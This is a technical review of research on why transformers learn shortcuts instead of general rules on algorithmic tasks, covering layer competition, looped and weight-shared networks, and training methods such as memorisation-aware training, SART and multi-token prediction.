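Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns first. If the first layer solves the task early, little training signal remains for the second. This resembles Qiu and colleagues' explanation of how learning a cue delays learning the rule, except that here two layers compete for the same task. Making the second layer's initial weights too large sometimes worsened length generalisation, apparently because the model then relied too little on the first layer.

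The 26 per cent figure also affects how to read comparisons of architectures. Altabaa and colleagues compared nine position encodings at three model sizes, and scored each configuration by the longest inputs that the best of its five seeds could handle. This is a sensible way to measure what a configuration can learn, but it can hide how often training fails. If each run has a 26 per cent chance of producing a model that generalises, at least one of five runs will do so about 78 per cent of the time.

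Whether a model was single-stage or two-stage also depended on the size of the task and of the network. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, every model with vectors of length 32 was two-stage and none with vectors of length 80 was. Models seem to use the second layer when the task is hard for one layer of that width.

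A second attention head can prevent the failure, as a second layer can. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model in one set-up was single-stage, yet all generalised to long lists. One-layer models with two heads also generalised, so sorting long lists does not require two layers. The failure is therefore specific to models that sort with a single head.

### The opposite result for finding a minimum

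The advantage of using both layers did not carry over to a simpler task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, allowing repeats. Some models again used both attention layers, but those that used only the first generalised better to longer lists.

Two-stage models did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. Single-stage models handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers.

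Repeats may be difficult because attention weights add up. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the second-smallest number has a score of a₂. The minimum receives more weight than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

With 100 copies, the difference must exceed 4.6. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the second layer helps to create such differences.

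In a third task, the model had to pay a sum by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that did not exceed the amount remaining. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, as in sorting, but the models did not split into two clear groups. A preference for the simplest solution would therefore help with finding a minimum and hurt with sorting. How well a solution generalises depends on whether the inputs it handles badly become more common at test time.

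### Changing the curve inside the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed function called a non-linearity to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Without the non-linearity, the layer could compute only weighted sums. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different non-linearity would suit algorithmic tasks better.

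The experiment had two stages. In the first, eight models with different random seeds trained at once and shared an adjustable curve. Each model adjusted its weights on one part of the data, while a separate part determined the shape of the curve. In the second stage, the curve was frozen and new models trained from scratch in the usual way. This shows whether the curve itself helps or only suited the weights that developed alongside it. The same method was applied to the function that turns attention scores into attention weights.

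The eight tasks included addition, copying, checking whether parentheses balance, and nested arithmetic. The new models learned faster and varied less between seeds than a standard transformer with settings tuned for each task. On ordinary addition and nested arithmetic, they needed a third to a half as many training steps. On nested arithmetic, the standard models fitted the training data but did not reach perfect test accuracy, and the new curve solved this problem.

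Changing the feed-forward layers produced most of the improvement. Changing the attention function as well made little further difference, and changing attention alone usually gave worse results. This does not prove that attention matters less, because Teney and colleagues found the attention function very hard to optimise and their method may have missed a better one.

Few of the gains carried over to other tasks. When the researchers trained models on each task with the curves optimised for every other task, the gains transferred mainly between closely related tasks, such as addition with digits in normal and reversed order. Many combinations did worse than a standard transformer. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better. For algorithmic tasks, then, a curve can give a model a bias that helps it learn one rule but hinders it on another.

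The method also improved length generalisation in copying. The model weights were trained on strings of 2 to 10 tokens and tested on strings of 16 to 20. Combining ALiBi with a new curve gave higher accuracy than ALiBi alone. But the researchers had chosen the curve using strings of up to 15 tokens, so its design drew on inputs longer than those used to train the weights. The comparison shows that a suitable curve exists, but does not show that it could be found by training on short strings.

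These experiments did not vary any cue. They are relevant to Liu and colleagues' parity models because a feed-forward layer's activation function could affect how the layer handles counts outside the training range, but neither study tested this.

### What attention maps show when models fail

*Attend or Perish* examines the internals of models that had failed on unfamiliar inputs, without changing their architecture. The study further trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, on six algorithmic tasks. It then combined the attention maps of all layers into one and calculated the share of attention that went to the tokens marked as needed in the benchmark's reference maps.

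| Task | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution | Attention to needed tokens in distribution | Attention to needed tokens out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Adding several numbers | 96.9% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Long multiplication | 86.0% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Tracking stored bits | 100% | 99.2% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
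| Translating symbols with a table | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Counting upwards | 100% | 65.7% | 44.3% | 37.7% |

Attention to the needed tokens fell in every task, even one where accuracy hardly changed. Longer inputs could explain part of the fall, because they spread attention over more tokens. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within the OOD test reduces this problem. In string reversal, the needed tokens received 4.6 per cent of attention when the answer was correct and 2.4 per cent when it was wrong. In counting, they received 41.4 per cent when it was correct and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong.

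The task of tracking stored bits showed the opposite pattern, with 19.5 per cent for correct answers and 38.3 per cent for errors. The model made few mistakes, so the figure for errors rests on little data, but it suggests that some errors arise after the model has attended to the right tokens. One possible source is the feed-forward layers, which the combined attention maps leave out.

The same architecture trained from scratch mastered only counting, and its only OOD score above zero was 50.2 per cent, for tracking stored bits. The fine-tuned model did much better on most tasks, so earlier training on text can matter as much as the architecture.

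Attention maps help to locate a failure, but they cannot identify a shortcut by themselves. A model that reverses strings correctly can place less than 10 per cent of its combined attention on the relevant position, so a low share does not prove that its method is wrong. A fall in that share could come from a positional shortcut that no longer points to the right place, or from a correct method that becomes less precise on longer inputs.

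### Do these studies measure reliance on a cue?

A model can be more accurate on unfamiliar inputs without relying less on a cue. Suppose two architectures learn from data in which a cue is usually right, and both follow it on 60 per cent of test inputs. On the remaining inputs, the first is right half the time and the second 90 per cent of the time. In a balanced yes-or-no test where the cue is right half the time, they score 50 and 66 per cent. The second scores higher only because it applies the rule more accurately when it doesn't follow the cue.

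Wen and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects. They trained models with several encodings on two kinds of string, one of which made context matching far less reliable, and tested them on strings where matching often fails. Their results link reliance on matching to the training data, but do not measure that reliance separately for each encoding. Gatmiry and colleagues kept the data fixed and showed that the initial weights can determine whether a model learns a general method or a shortcut, though their shortcut depends on rare inputs rather than on an added cue.

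The other studies compare how well architectures generalise, or where they attend, without varying a cue. Kirk's study did vary biases, but its abstract does not rank the designs. There is good evidence that each component can change the method a transformer learns, but much less evidence that any component makes the transformer less likely to use a cue in its training data.

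## Does reusing the same layers protect against shortcuts?

Reusing the same layers helps a transformer learn rules that repeat a single step, but it does not prevent shortcuts. In one direct comparison, networks with shared and separate layers learned the same shortcut first. Sharing layers helped with longer inputs, but the benefit was limited.

### Two kinds of recurrence

A recurrent network applies the same update again and again. An LSTM does this along the input. For each token x_t, it updates its memory h by

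h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t),

using the same function g for every token. A looped transformer instead repeats the same block of layers, F, on the whole sequence. If H_k stands for all its vectors after k loops, then

H_{k+1} = F(H_k).

Weight sharing means using the same weights in several layers, instead of different weights in each layer as in an ordinary transformer. Some designs also add the original input again at every loop through the shared layers.

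This design suits rules that repeat a step. For example, to find `c` in `a=+1; b=-a; c=-b`, a solver works out `b` from `a`, then `c` from `b`. If each loop carries out one such step, the network can solve a longer chain by running more loops. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has to learn the step separately, and training on short chains does little to teach it to the later layers. The overview *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that looped transformers generalise well to longer inputs when the number of loops grows with input length.

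### Exact solutions with few layers

The step-by-step machines that Liu and colleagues study are called finite automata. Each has a fixed set of states, and on reading the symbol σ_t it moves to the state

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

For the parity of a bit string, the state is either "even" or "odd", and only a 1 switches it. Starting from "even", the string `1011` changes the state to odd, odd, even and odd after each successive bit.

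Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer needs only about log T layers for a string of T symbols. Each symbol stands for a function from states to states, and a layer can combine neighbouring functions without knowing the current state. For `1011`, the functions are switch, keep, switch, switch. The first layer combines them in pairs into "switch" and "keep", and the second combines those into "switch". Each layer doubles the number of symbols each function covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols.

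For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough for strings of any length. Whether it is enough depends on the automaton's groups, which are sets of reversible state changes. A group is solvable if it breaks down into parts where the order of the changes doesn't matter, so counting is enough for each part. The group of all rearrangements of four objects is solvable, but A₅, the group of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, is not. For automata with non-solvable groups, no constant number of layers works at a reasonable network width, unless two complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are equal.

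These solutions are exact in principle. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, and the best of 20 runs for each automaton scored above 99 per cent on new strings of length 100. But training was unstable, and accuracy in some runs fell as training continued.

The learned versions were less reliable on other inputs. The parity models had trouble with unusual proportions of 1s and became much less accurate on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the positions during training, so that the model had seen every position in the test, helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM was perfectly accurate in both tests.

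Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer to write out the intermediate states in a scratchpad, and made its attention favour recent tokens. This model also remained perfect in both tests. Each state it writes becomes part of the input for the next step, so it can apply δ to the latest state and the next symbol without counting the 1s. Because a transformer uses the same network for every token it writes, it can work recurrently through its own output even with separate layers.

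### BERT and ALBERT on chains of assignments

In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) compared BERT, which has 12 separate layers, with ALBERT, which uses one layer 12 times. In their task, LEGO, the model reads assignments such as `a=+1; b=-a; c=+b` in shuffled order and must give the value of every variable.

Every input contained a chain of 12 variables, but in one experiment the models learned from the answers for only the first six. BERT did somewhat better than guessing on the seventh variable and no better than guessing on the rest. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than guessing on the ninth. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain BERT's failure, since the training inputs were as long as the test inputs.

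LEGO also has a shortcut. The last variable in the chain is the only one that appears just once, and its value is +1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. A model can therefore find this value without following the chain. This shortcut fails if a clause is repeated. For example, `a=+1; b=-a; b=-a` has two minus signs, but `b` is −1.

When the researchers trained both networks from random weights on all 12 answers, accuracy on the last variable rose before accuracy on almost all the others. It then dropped and rose again with the rest, which suggests that both networks stopped using the shortcut once they had to solve the whole chain.

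In another experiment, the models learned either from the first five answers alone or from those five and the last one. Adding the last answer gave them more information but also made the shortcut useful. BERT became worse at the sixth variable and ALBERT at the seventh. This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the same shortcut was available to both architectures and harmed both.

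Zhang, Backurs and colleagues also checked whether ALBERT did better just because it has fewer weights. They shortened BERT's vectors to give it about as many weights as ALBERT, and this smaller BERT failed even on the variables it was trained on. Having few weights is therefore not enough to match ALBERT, but shortening the vectors also leaves each layer less room to store information.

It is less certain whether ALBERT follows the chain one step at a time. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer to read out the variables, and found that the number of solved steps grew more evenly from layer to layer in ALBERT than in BERT. But some 12-layer models, especially a pretrained BERT, also did well on chains of 20 variables after learning from the first 14 answers, which a network that solved one variable per layer could not do.

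### Learning several tasks in sequence

A general procedure should also help with later tasks that have the same structure. Redman, Johnson and Robinson tested this in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026), using a version of LEGO based on the six symmetries of a triangle. They made three tasks, each with two possible values and an operation that switches between them. They trained the models on one task after another, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) per task, with chains of four variables, and tested them on chains of up to six.

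| Measure | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth variable, first task | 100% | 100% |
| Fifth and sixth variables, first task | about 50%, the same as guessing | Well above guessing |
| Learning the later tasks | Weaker benefit from the first task; one run in four failed | Faster than the first task |
| Earlier tasks after training on a new one | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Accuracy on earlier tasks fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, probably because each task had its own pair of values and the models now output only values from the newest pair. Keeping 1 per cent of the old examples in the training data almost completely prevented this drop in smaller versions of both networks. ALBERT's shared procedure helped it learn new tasks but did not stop it from forgetting earlier ones.

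Redman and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. BERT could solve chains of four variables with two layers, whereas ALBERT needed at least four layers for this and six to be nearly perfect on the fifth variable. We would expect this if ALBERT solves the chain step by step and BERT does not.

The attention patterns support the same conclusion. In a six-layer ALBERT, tokens in one clause mostly attended to the clause before it in the chain. In the later layers of a six-layer BERT, tokens in all the clauses attended to a single token in the first clause. Redman and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a loop and the second as a shortcut, but acknowledge they have not shown that the attention pattern causes ALBERT to work as a loop. BERT's failure on the fifth variable is stronger evidence that its method depended on the training length.

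Neither network could combine what it had learned separately. In a further experiment, the tasks shared a value and the test mixed all of them in one chain. The small ALBERT scored about 35 per cent on the fifth variable, a little better than guessing, and nearly 60 per cent when its training kept old examples. It scored 85 per cent when trained on the mixed task from the start. ALBERT came close to that score when each new stage of training also included the earlier tasks, but BERT trained this way did not match its own score from mixed training. Redman and colleagues suggest that BERT's early shortcut had become entrenched.

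### How much data each network needs

A model that reuses the same update should learn something about long inputs from short ones. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues measured this in *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* (2026) using modular addition, in which a model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by m. When m = 2, the task is parity. They compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which is a recurrent network that multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current input.

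For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. When the training data gave only the final answers for bit strings of 2 to 20 bits, the LSTM needed 64 examples and the state-space model needed 38. The transformer did not learn the task even with the largest training set.

Writing out the running totals after the input made the task much easier for the transformer. It then needed 19 examples if all the strings had 20 bits, but 744 if the lengths varied from 2 to 20. To measure how much learning one length helps with another, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor,

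κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N_n is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L with one model. A κ well above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. If κ is below 1, it takes less data to train a separate model for each length. The table gives κ for addition with m = 5 and lists of up to 10 numbers.

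| Network | Final answer only | Totals written after the whole list | Total given after each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.82 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| LSTM | 21.09 | 1.03 | 4.10 |
| Dense state-space model | 35.13 | 1.11 | 9.83 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. They infer this from the amount of data, since κ does not measure which weights a network uses. But the conclusion fits their tests on lists twice as long as those in training, where the transformer never did noticeably better than guessing. The LSTM was perfect in most settings when it had been trained with the running total after each number.

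The recurrent networks lost their advantage when they had to write all the totals after reading the list. Their sharing factors fell to about 1, and they also failed on longer lists. In this format, a recurrent network has to store the whole list in its memory, so the task becomes one of memory rather than addition.

The transformer's lowest sharing factor, 0.28, occurred in this format. A likely reason is that the model has to find the right number in the list for each total it writes. For lists of the same length, this number is always the same distance back, but the distance changes with the length. This would also explain why written steps were not enough here but worked for Liu and colleagues, who made attention favour recent tokens.

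### More loops than in-distribution accuracy requires

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test. They varied the number of loops in training and used a task that requires repeated jumps. The model starts at the last symbol, finds that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, jumps to the symbol after it, and repeats from there. In `b d a b c a`, the first jump goes from the final `a` to the `b` in position 4, and the second goes to the `d` in position 2.

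The models had to make four jumps. The positions they landed on always added up to an even number in the training data and an odd number in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In-distribution accuracy was almost 100 per cent with about two loops, but OOD accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops. Choosing the number of loops by in-distribution accuracy would therefore have given far too few for the best OOD accuracy.

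Xue and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that repetition restricts which functions a model can represent. Suppose the true rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, and the training data contain only the first two cases. A model that can represent any function may send 2 anywhere. If the model has to apply the same function f twice, fitting the data requires f(f(0)) = 1 and f(f(1)) = 2. Then f must send 0 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so applying it twice to 2 gives 0, the correct answer.

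More repetition does not always help in this example. If the model has to apply f three times, the only function that fits the two training cases sends 2 to 1, which is wrong. Xue and colleagues prove that for a similar cycle of 2,311 points, the true rule is the only one that fits the training cases for at least three quarters of all sufficiently large numbers of repetitions.

The second mechanism applies when the shortcut remains available. It depends on regularisation, meaning any feature of training that favours some solutions over others, such as a penalty on large weights. In the paper's example, a model adds the outputs of two parts. One can memorise the training answers but doesn't help with other inputs. The other computes the true rule, doubling a number, but can multiply by at most 1.1 in each loop.

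With one loop, the second part falls far short, so the model relies on memorised answers. After eight loops, the second part can reach 1.1⁸ = 2.14, and the penalty on memorising favours the true rule. The out-of-distribution error falls from at least 0.81 to at most 0.056, while the in-distribution error stays below 0.006.

The results of the experiment with jumps are consistent with both mechanisms but do not show which one was responsible, or which shortcut the models with few loops had learned. Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that some shortcuts may survive repetition with little penalty, in which case more loops may not help.

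### What looping costs

Looped networks can be hard to train. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained them to combine sequences of rearrangements and output the result after each element. The successful models solved a fixed number of additional positions in each loop. But for A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements, only 8 of 22 runs learned to do this.

The same researchers trained looped models to compute the parity of every prefix of a 32-bit string. All four runs were perfect at that length. Two got at least 96 per cent of the strings entirely right at 128 bits, but none at 256. The other two failed at 64 bits.

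Running too many loops can also reduce accuracy. One group of models for rearranging four objects was 97 per cent accurate on sequences of 32 elements after 16 loops, but 78 per cent after 48. Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoid this by measuring how many positions a model solves per loop and stopping when it should have reached the end of the sequence.

Their comparison of shared and separate layers is less favourable to sharing than they suggest. The table gives the average accuracy per position at length 64 for networks that pass the input through 12 layers.

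| Task | Comparison | One set of weights | 12 separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging four objects | Same width | 21% | 26% |
| Rearranging four objects | Same number of weights | 21% | 15% |
| A₅ | Same width | 10% | 15% |
| A₅ | Same number of weights | 10% | 5% |

Sharing layers helped only when the separate layers had to be narrower to keep the number of weights equal. Each setting had three runs and scores were low throughout, so this is weak evidence that sharing itself is an advantage.

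Errors can also build up from loop to loop. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained looped transformers on inputs of up to 12 tokens to follow a series of relations from one entity to the next. One model kept the current entity at a fixed position and applied one relation per loop. On inputs of 30 tokens, it got only 5.5 per cent of steps 12 to 19 right. When they replaced the vector at that position with the one from a matching 20-token input, accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6 per cent. The model still had a usable procedure, but the vector it worked on had deteriorated.

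A looped network doesn't have to carry out one step of the rule per loop. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), one model learned to take eight steps through a graph in eight loops and another learned to do it in six, and models could reach the same answer in different ways. Liang and colleagues found correct answers on long inputs even when they could not read most of the intermediate values from the network. This happened mainly on tasks where some of the information stops mattering. For example, if the next step is to multiply by 10 and keep the remainder after division by 50, the model only needs the current number's remainder after division by 5, so leaving out the rest is efficient and does not make the answer wrong.

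Looping may have a drawback outside algorithmic tasks too. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) cites an experiment with language models trained on 250 billion tokens, in which looping favoured reasoning but made the models worse at memorising and at predicting text.

### Ordinary transformers with suitable data

Separate layers do not prevent a transformer from learning an iterative rule. Ye and colleagues' two-layer network learned graph connectivity once its training graphs were within its limit. On LEGO, a BERT pretrained on ordinary text solved much longer chains than one trained from random weights, and it did not first learn to count minus signs.

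Zhang, Backurs and colleagues traced much of this benefit to two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and the other linking neighbouring tokens. When they trained a new BERT to produce these patterns on random sequences, it gained much of the same benefit without any text. Training on chains of varied lengths also helped BERT extrapolate.

However, an ordinary transformer has to write out intermediate steps when answering directly would take more computation than its layers can do, whereas a looped network can run longer. This is the strongest argument for looping, but it does not address whether the network learns the rule or the cue. If an added bit gives the answer to an XOR problem in 90 per cent of the training examples, a looped network can copy that bit in its first loop and leave the answer unchanged in every later loop.

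## Which changes to the training method reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Balancing the SimpleLogic puzzles and leaving out graphs beyond a network's capacity both changed the training examples. Researchers can also keep the examples and change how the model learns from them, through the loss, the supervision or the reward. Several of these methods greatly reduced reliance on a shortcut in their own tests. They differ in what the designer must know about the cue, and some of the tests are more convincing than others.

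### Making the cue less useful in training

The toy problem in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* showed that memorising the exceptions to a cue can remove the errors that would push a network towards the rule. The paper also proves this for a linear classifier. When each input includes many random numbers of its own, the trained classifier fits the training data perfectly but gives the cue's answer on practically every new input. Without those numbers, it still fits the training data perfectly, but it follows the rule. The result holds even when the bias strength is just above one half, provided the cue is strong enough for the classifier to learn it first.

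The proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training, needs a prediction for each training example from a network that has not seen it. The method splits the data into random halves, trains a network on each half, and has each network predict the labels of the other half. Neither network can have memorised those labels, so its predictions mostly reflect the cue. The main network then trains with the loss

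−log softmax(f(x) + log p(x))_y,

where f(x) is the list of scores (logits) it gives to the possible answers, p(x) is the list of held-out probabilities after a correction for systematic errors, and y is the correct answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the cue has a bias strength of 0.9, and the held-out probability of the cue's answer is also 0.9. Before the main network has learned anything, the shift gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on an ordinary example and 0.1 on an exception. Each example pushes the scores in proportion to the remaining error, which is 0.1 on an ordinary example and 0.9 on an exception. Nine ordinary examples therefore push the network towards the cue by 0.9 in total, and one exception pushes it away by the same amount. All ten push it towards the rule. In standard training, every example starts with an error of 0.5, so the nine ordinary examples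 push the network towards the cue by 4.5 and the exception pushes it away by only 0.5.

The researchers tested the method on images and text with known cues. In Waterbirds, for example, the background of a picture usually matches the type of bird. They grouped the test examples by correct answer and cue, and reported accuracy in the worst group, typically one where the cue points to the wrong answer. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, normally requires the cue's value for every training example, but here it used groups inferred from the held-out networks' mistakes.

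| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO with inferred groups | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 54.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 67.9% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 67.2% | 72.2% | 68.1% |

None of these results required annotations of the cue. The similar scores in the last two columns suggest that the held-out predictions matter more than how the loss uses them.

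The method needs training examples that are exceptions to the cue. At a bias strength of 100 per cent, the held-out networks can get every example right by using the cue, so their mistakes cannot reveal it. The method may also be less useful on algorithmic tasks with an endless supply of fresh examples, because a model has little opportunity to memorise them. This is a prediction, since the paper includes no algorithmic task. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the rule under those conditions without any such shift.

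### Correcting the gradients with trusted examples

Training examples that do harm can be identified using a small trusted set of examples that follow the true rule. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set in Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART). For each training example, SART compares the gradient, which determines how the example would change the model's weights, with the average gradient on the trusted set. An example gets a high "ShortcutScore" if the two gradients point in different directions, or if most of its gradient comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. SART gives high-scoring examples less weight in training.

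It also changes the direction of their gradients. When the cosine between g and v is below 0.3, SART replaces g with

g − (g·v / |v|²) v.

If the cosine is negative, this removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on the trusted set. If it is between 0 and 0.3, the same formula removes a part that would have lowered that loss. The gradients of shortcut examples mostly had negative cosines in the experiments, which may be why removing the helpful part did little damage.

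Cao and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three synthetic tasks. Each task had 2,000 training examples and 500 trusted ones. In the arithmetic task, the model must decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. The other two tasks concern financial compliance and the direction of a causal effect. The researchers compared SART with eleven other methods. They reported "clean" accuracy on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the rule and "perturbed" accuracy on inputs where it doesn't. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

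| Training method | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO, with the cue annotated | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Removing examples the model is very confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing examples with a harmful estimated influence | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART, reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| SART, gradient correction only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
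| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

These gains are large, but the benchmark does not test reliance on a cue in the usual sense, because the shortcut fits the training labels better than the true rule does. The shortcut determined the labels of 70 per cent of the training examples, and the rule determined the other 30 per cent. If a and b are random digits from 0 to 9, the shortcut and the rule agree on 75 of the 100 possible inputs. The shortcut then matches 92.5 per cent of the training labels, and the rule matches 82.5 per cent.

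Cao and colleagues' task is closer to learning from systematically wrong labels with the help of a trusted set. Nothing in the 2,000 training examples alone indicates that the minority labels are the correct ones, so ordinary training and several of the other methods unsurprisingly failed. On XOR with an added bit, by contrast, every label is correct and only the intended rule fits them all.

SART needs 500 trusted examples with correct labels, a quarter of the size of the training data, but no annotations of the cue. None of the eleven methods trains on these examples directly, although that would be a natural comparison. If the operands are digits, 500 random examples would contain about 99 per cent of all possible inputs to the arithmetic task.

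Some of the reported figures are also questionable. On arithmetic, ordinary training gave 77.6 per cent clean and 3.2 per cent perturbed accuracy. A model that follows the shortcut so closely should score nearly 100 per cent where the shortcut is right. Its score is closer to the 75 per cent it would get on random pairs of digits, so the "clean" test may have included inputs on which the shortcut is wrong. Cao and colleagues also report two sets of results for SART with the same settings, 87.6 and 74.2 per cent in their table of hyperparameter settings and 92.5 and 87.9 per cent in the main results. Even the lower figures are better than those of the other methods, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the experiment provides little evidence about cues in correctly labelled data.

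### Training on balanced queries

If the designer knows the cue's value in every training example, the designer can train the model on questions where the cue is useless. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* did this in 2024 for a transformer that learns from labelled examples in its input. A pretrained vision network turned each Waterbirds picture into a list of 768 numbers. The transformer, with 80 million parameters, received up to 512 labelled pictures and classified a new one. The background matched the label in 90 per cent of the labelled pictures.

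With ordinary training, the model was about as accurate after 4 labelled pictures as after 512, because it had stored the classification task in its weights and was not using the examples. To prevent this, a modified training method shuffled the order of each picture's 768 numbers, using a different order for each input sequence but the same order for all pictures within a sequence. This removed any fixed link between the numbers and the labels, so the model had to infer the link from the examples.

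As a second remedy, aimed at the cue, the researchers followed each labelled picture with a query from a balanced selection, in which the background carried no information about the bird. They computed the loss only on these queries and prevented all other tokens from attending to them. A single pass through a sequence thus trained the model on as many queries as there were labelled pictures.

A harder version of the dataset adds to each picture a vector that perfectly identifies its background. The table gives worst-group accuracy on this version with 512 labelled pictures.

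| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary in-context training | 82.0% |
| Shuffled numbers only | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries only | 82.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |
| Group DRO, trained on the same labelled pictures | 86.9% |

Neither shuffling nor balanced queries helped alone. Shuffling made the model learn from its examples, but the cue was usually right in those examples. Without shuffling, the model ignored its examples, so balanced queries had little effect.

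The combined method did not teach models a general way to avoid cues. A model trained on the original Waterbirds pictures scored 100 per cent on the harder version where the background agreed with the label and 0 per cent where it did not. The researchers then trained models on many synthetic tasks, each with two species and a different cue made by copying some numbers from one species to the other. With 256 labelled pictures, the best of these models reached 92 per cent worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds, a task it had never seen. It reached only about 2 per cent on the harder version, where the cue was much stronger and of a different kind from those in training.

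### A lookup that uses up the training signal

In the path-star task, the shortcut comes from the way language models normally train. The graph has a start node from which several arms of equal length extend. The model receives all the edges in random order, the start node and a target at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm. With start `s` and target `t`, the edges might be

`d e`, `s a`, `b t`, `c d`, `a b`, `s c`

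and the answer is `s a b t`. The only real decision is whether to begin with `a` or `c`. To make it, the model can work backwards from `t` to `b` and from `b` to `a`.

Under teacher forcing, the standard method, the model receives the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. It therefore sees `a` when predicting `b`, and can look up the edge `a b`. The same lookup gives `t`. Only predicting `a` requires a search, so only one token per example provides a training signal for the search. In practice, the model learns the lookup and guesses the first node. With D arms, it guesses correctly one time in D, even on the same kind of graph it trained on.

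Bachmann and Nagarajan devised the task in 2024 to expose a weakness of next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that ordinary decoder-only transformers can learn it if the supervision changes. His models had eight layers and trained on 100 million fresh examples. With standard supervision, they failed even on graphs with nine nodes. Each of the following changes made at least some small graphs learnable.

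| Change to the supervision | Can the model still use the lookup in training? |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the earlier output tokens | Only where the previous token is intact |
| Train the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm at every step | Yes, but only for the next node |
| Name any node on the arm as the target, not just the last | Yes |
| Train on branching trees and test on path-star graphs | Only for some nodes |
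| Vary the length of the arms | Yes |

Blocking the lookup is therefore unnecessary. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they divide the search into smaller problems. If the target is two edges from the start, the model needs one backward step to find the first node, and longer searches repeat that step. Ran-Milo and colleagues' models similarly learned to follow long chains by training on examples that start near the end of the chain.

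Frydenlund's failed experiments support this explanation. He had models write intermediate results before the answer, a technique that worked well for Liu and colleagues' automata. In one set of experiments, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the first nodes and the last nodes, but could not match those from the same arm. Following an arm from one end to the other was too hard even when the model did not have to choose between arms.

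These methods require no annotations, but the designer has to understand the task well enough to create useful smaller problems. All the methods failed as the arms became longer or more numerous. The result also depended on the set-up, as naming any node as the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund returned to a fixed dataset, a larger set of node names and the original input order.

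### Predicting more than the next token

Later work found a simpler change that also makes the path-star task learnable. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several future tokens at once, using a separate output layer for each. During testing, the models still wrote one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 per cent accuracy however much data they received. Training models to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples.

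Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by analysing a two-layer transformer on graphs whose arms have three nodes. In these graphs, the second token after the start is the target, which is already given in the input. Learning to predict this token teaches the first layer to attend to the target. The second layer can then find the node with an edge to the target, which is the first step of the path. With next-token prediction alone, both layers must learn their parts from the same error signal, and neither part is useful without the other. The proof covers only this simplified network, but a standard eight-layer transformer developed similar attention patterns on larger graphs.

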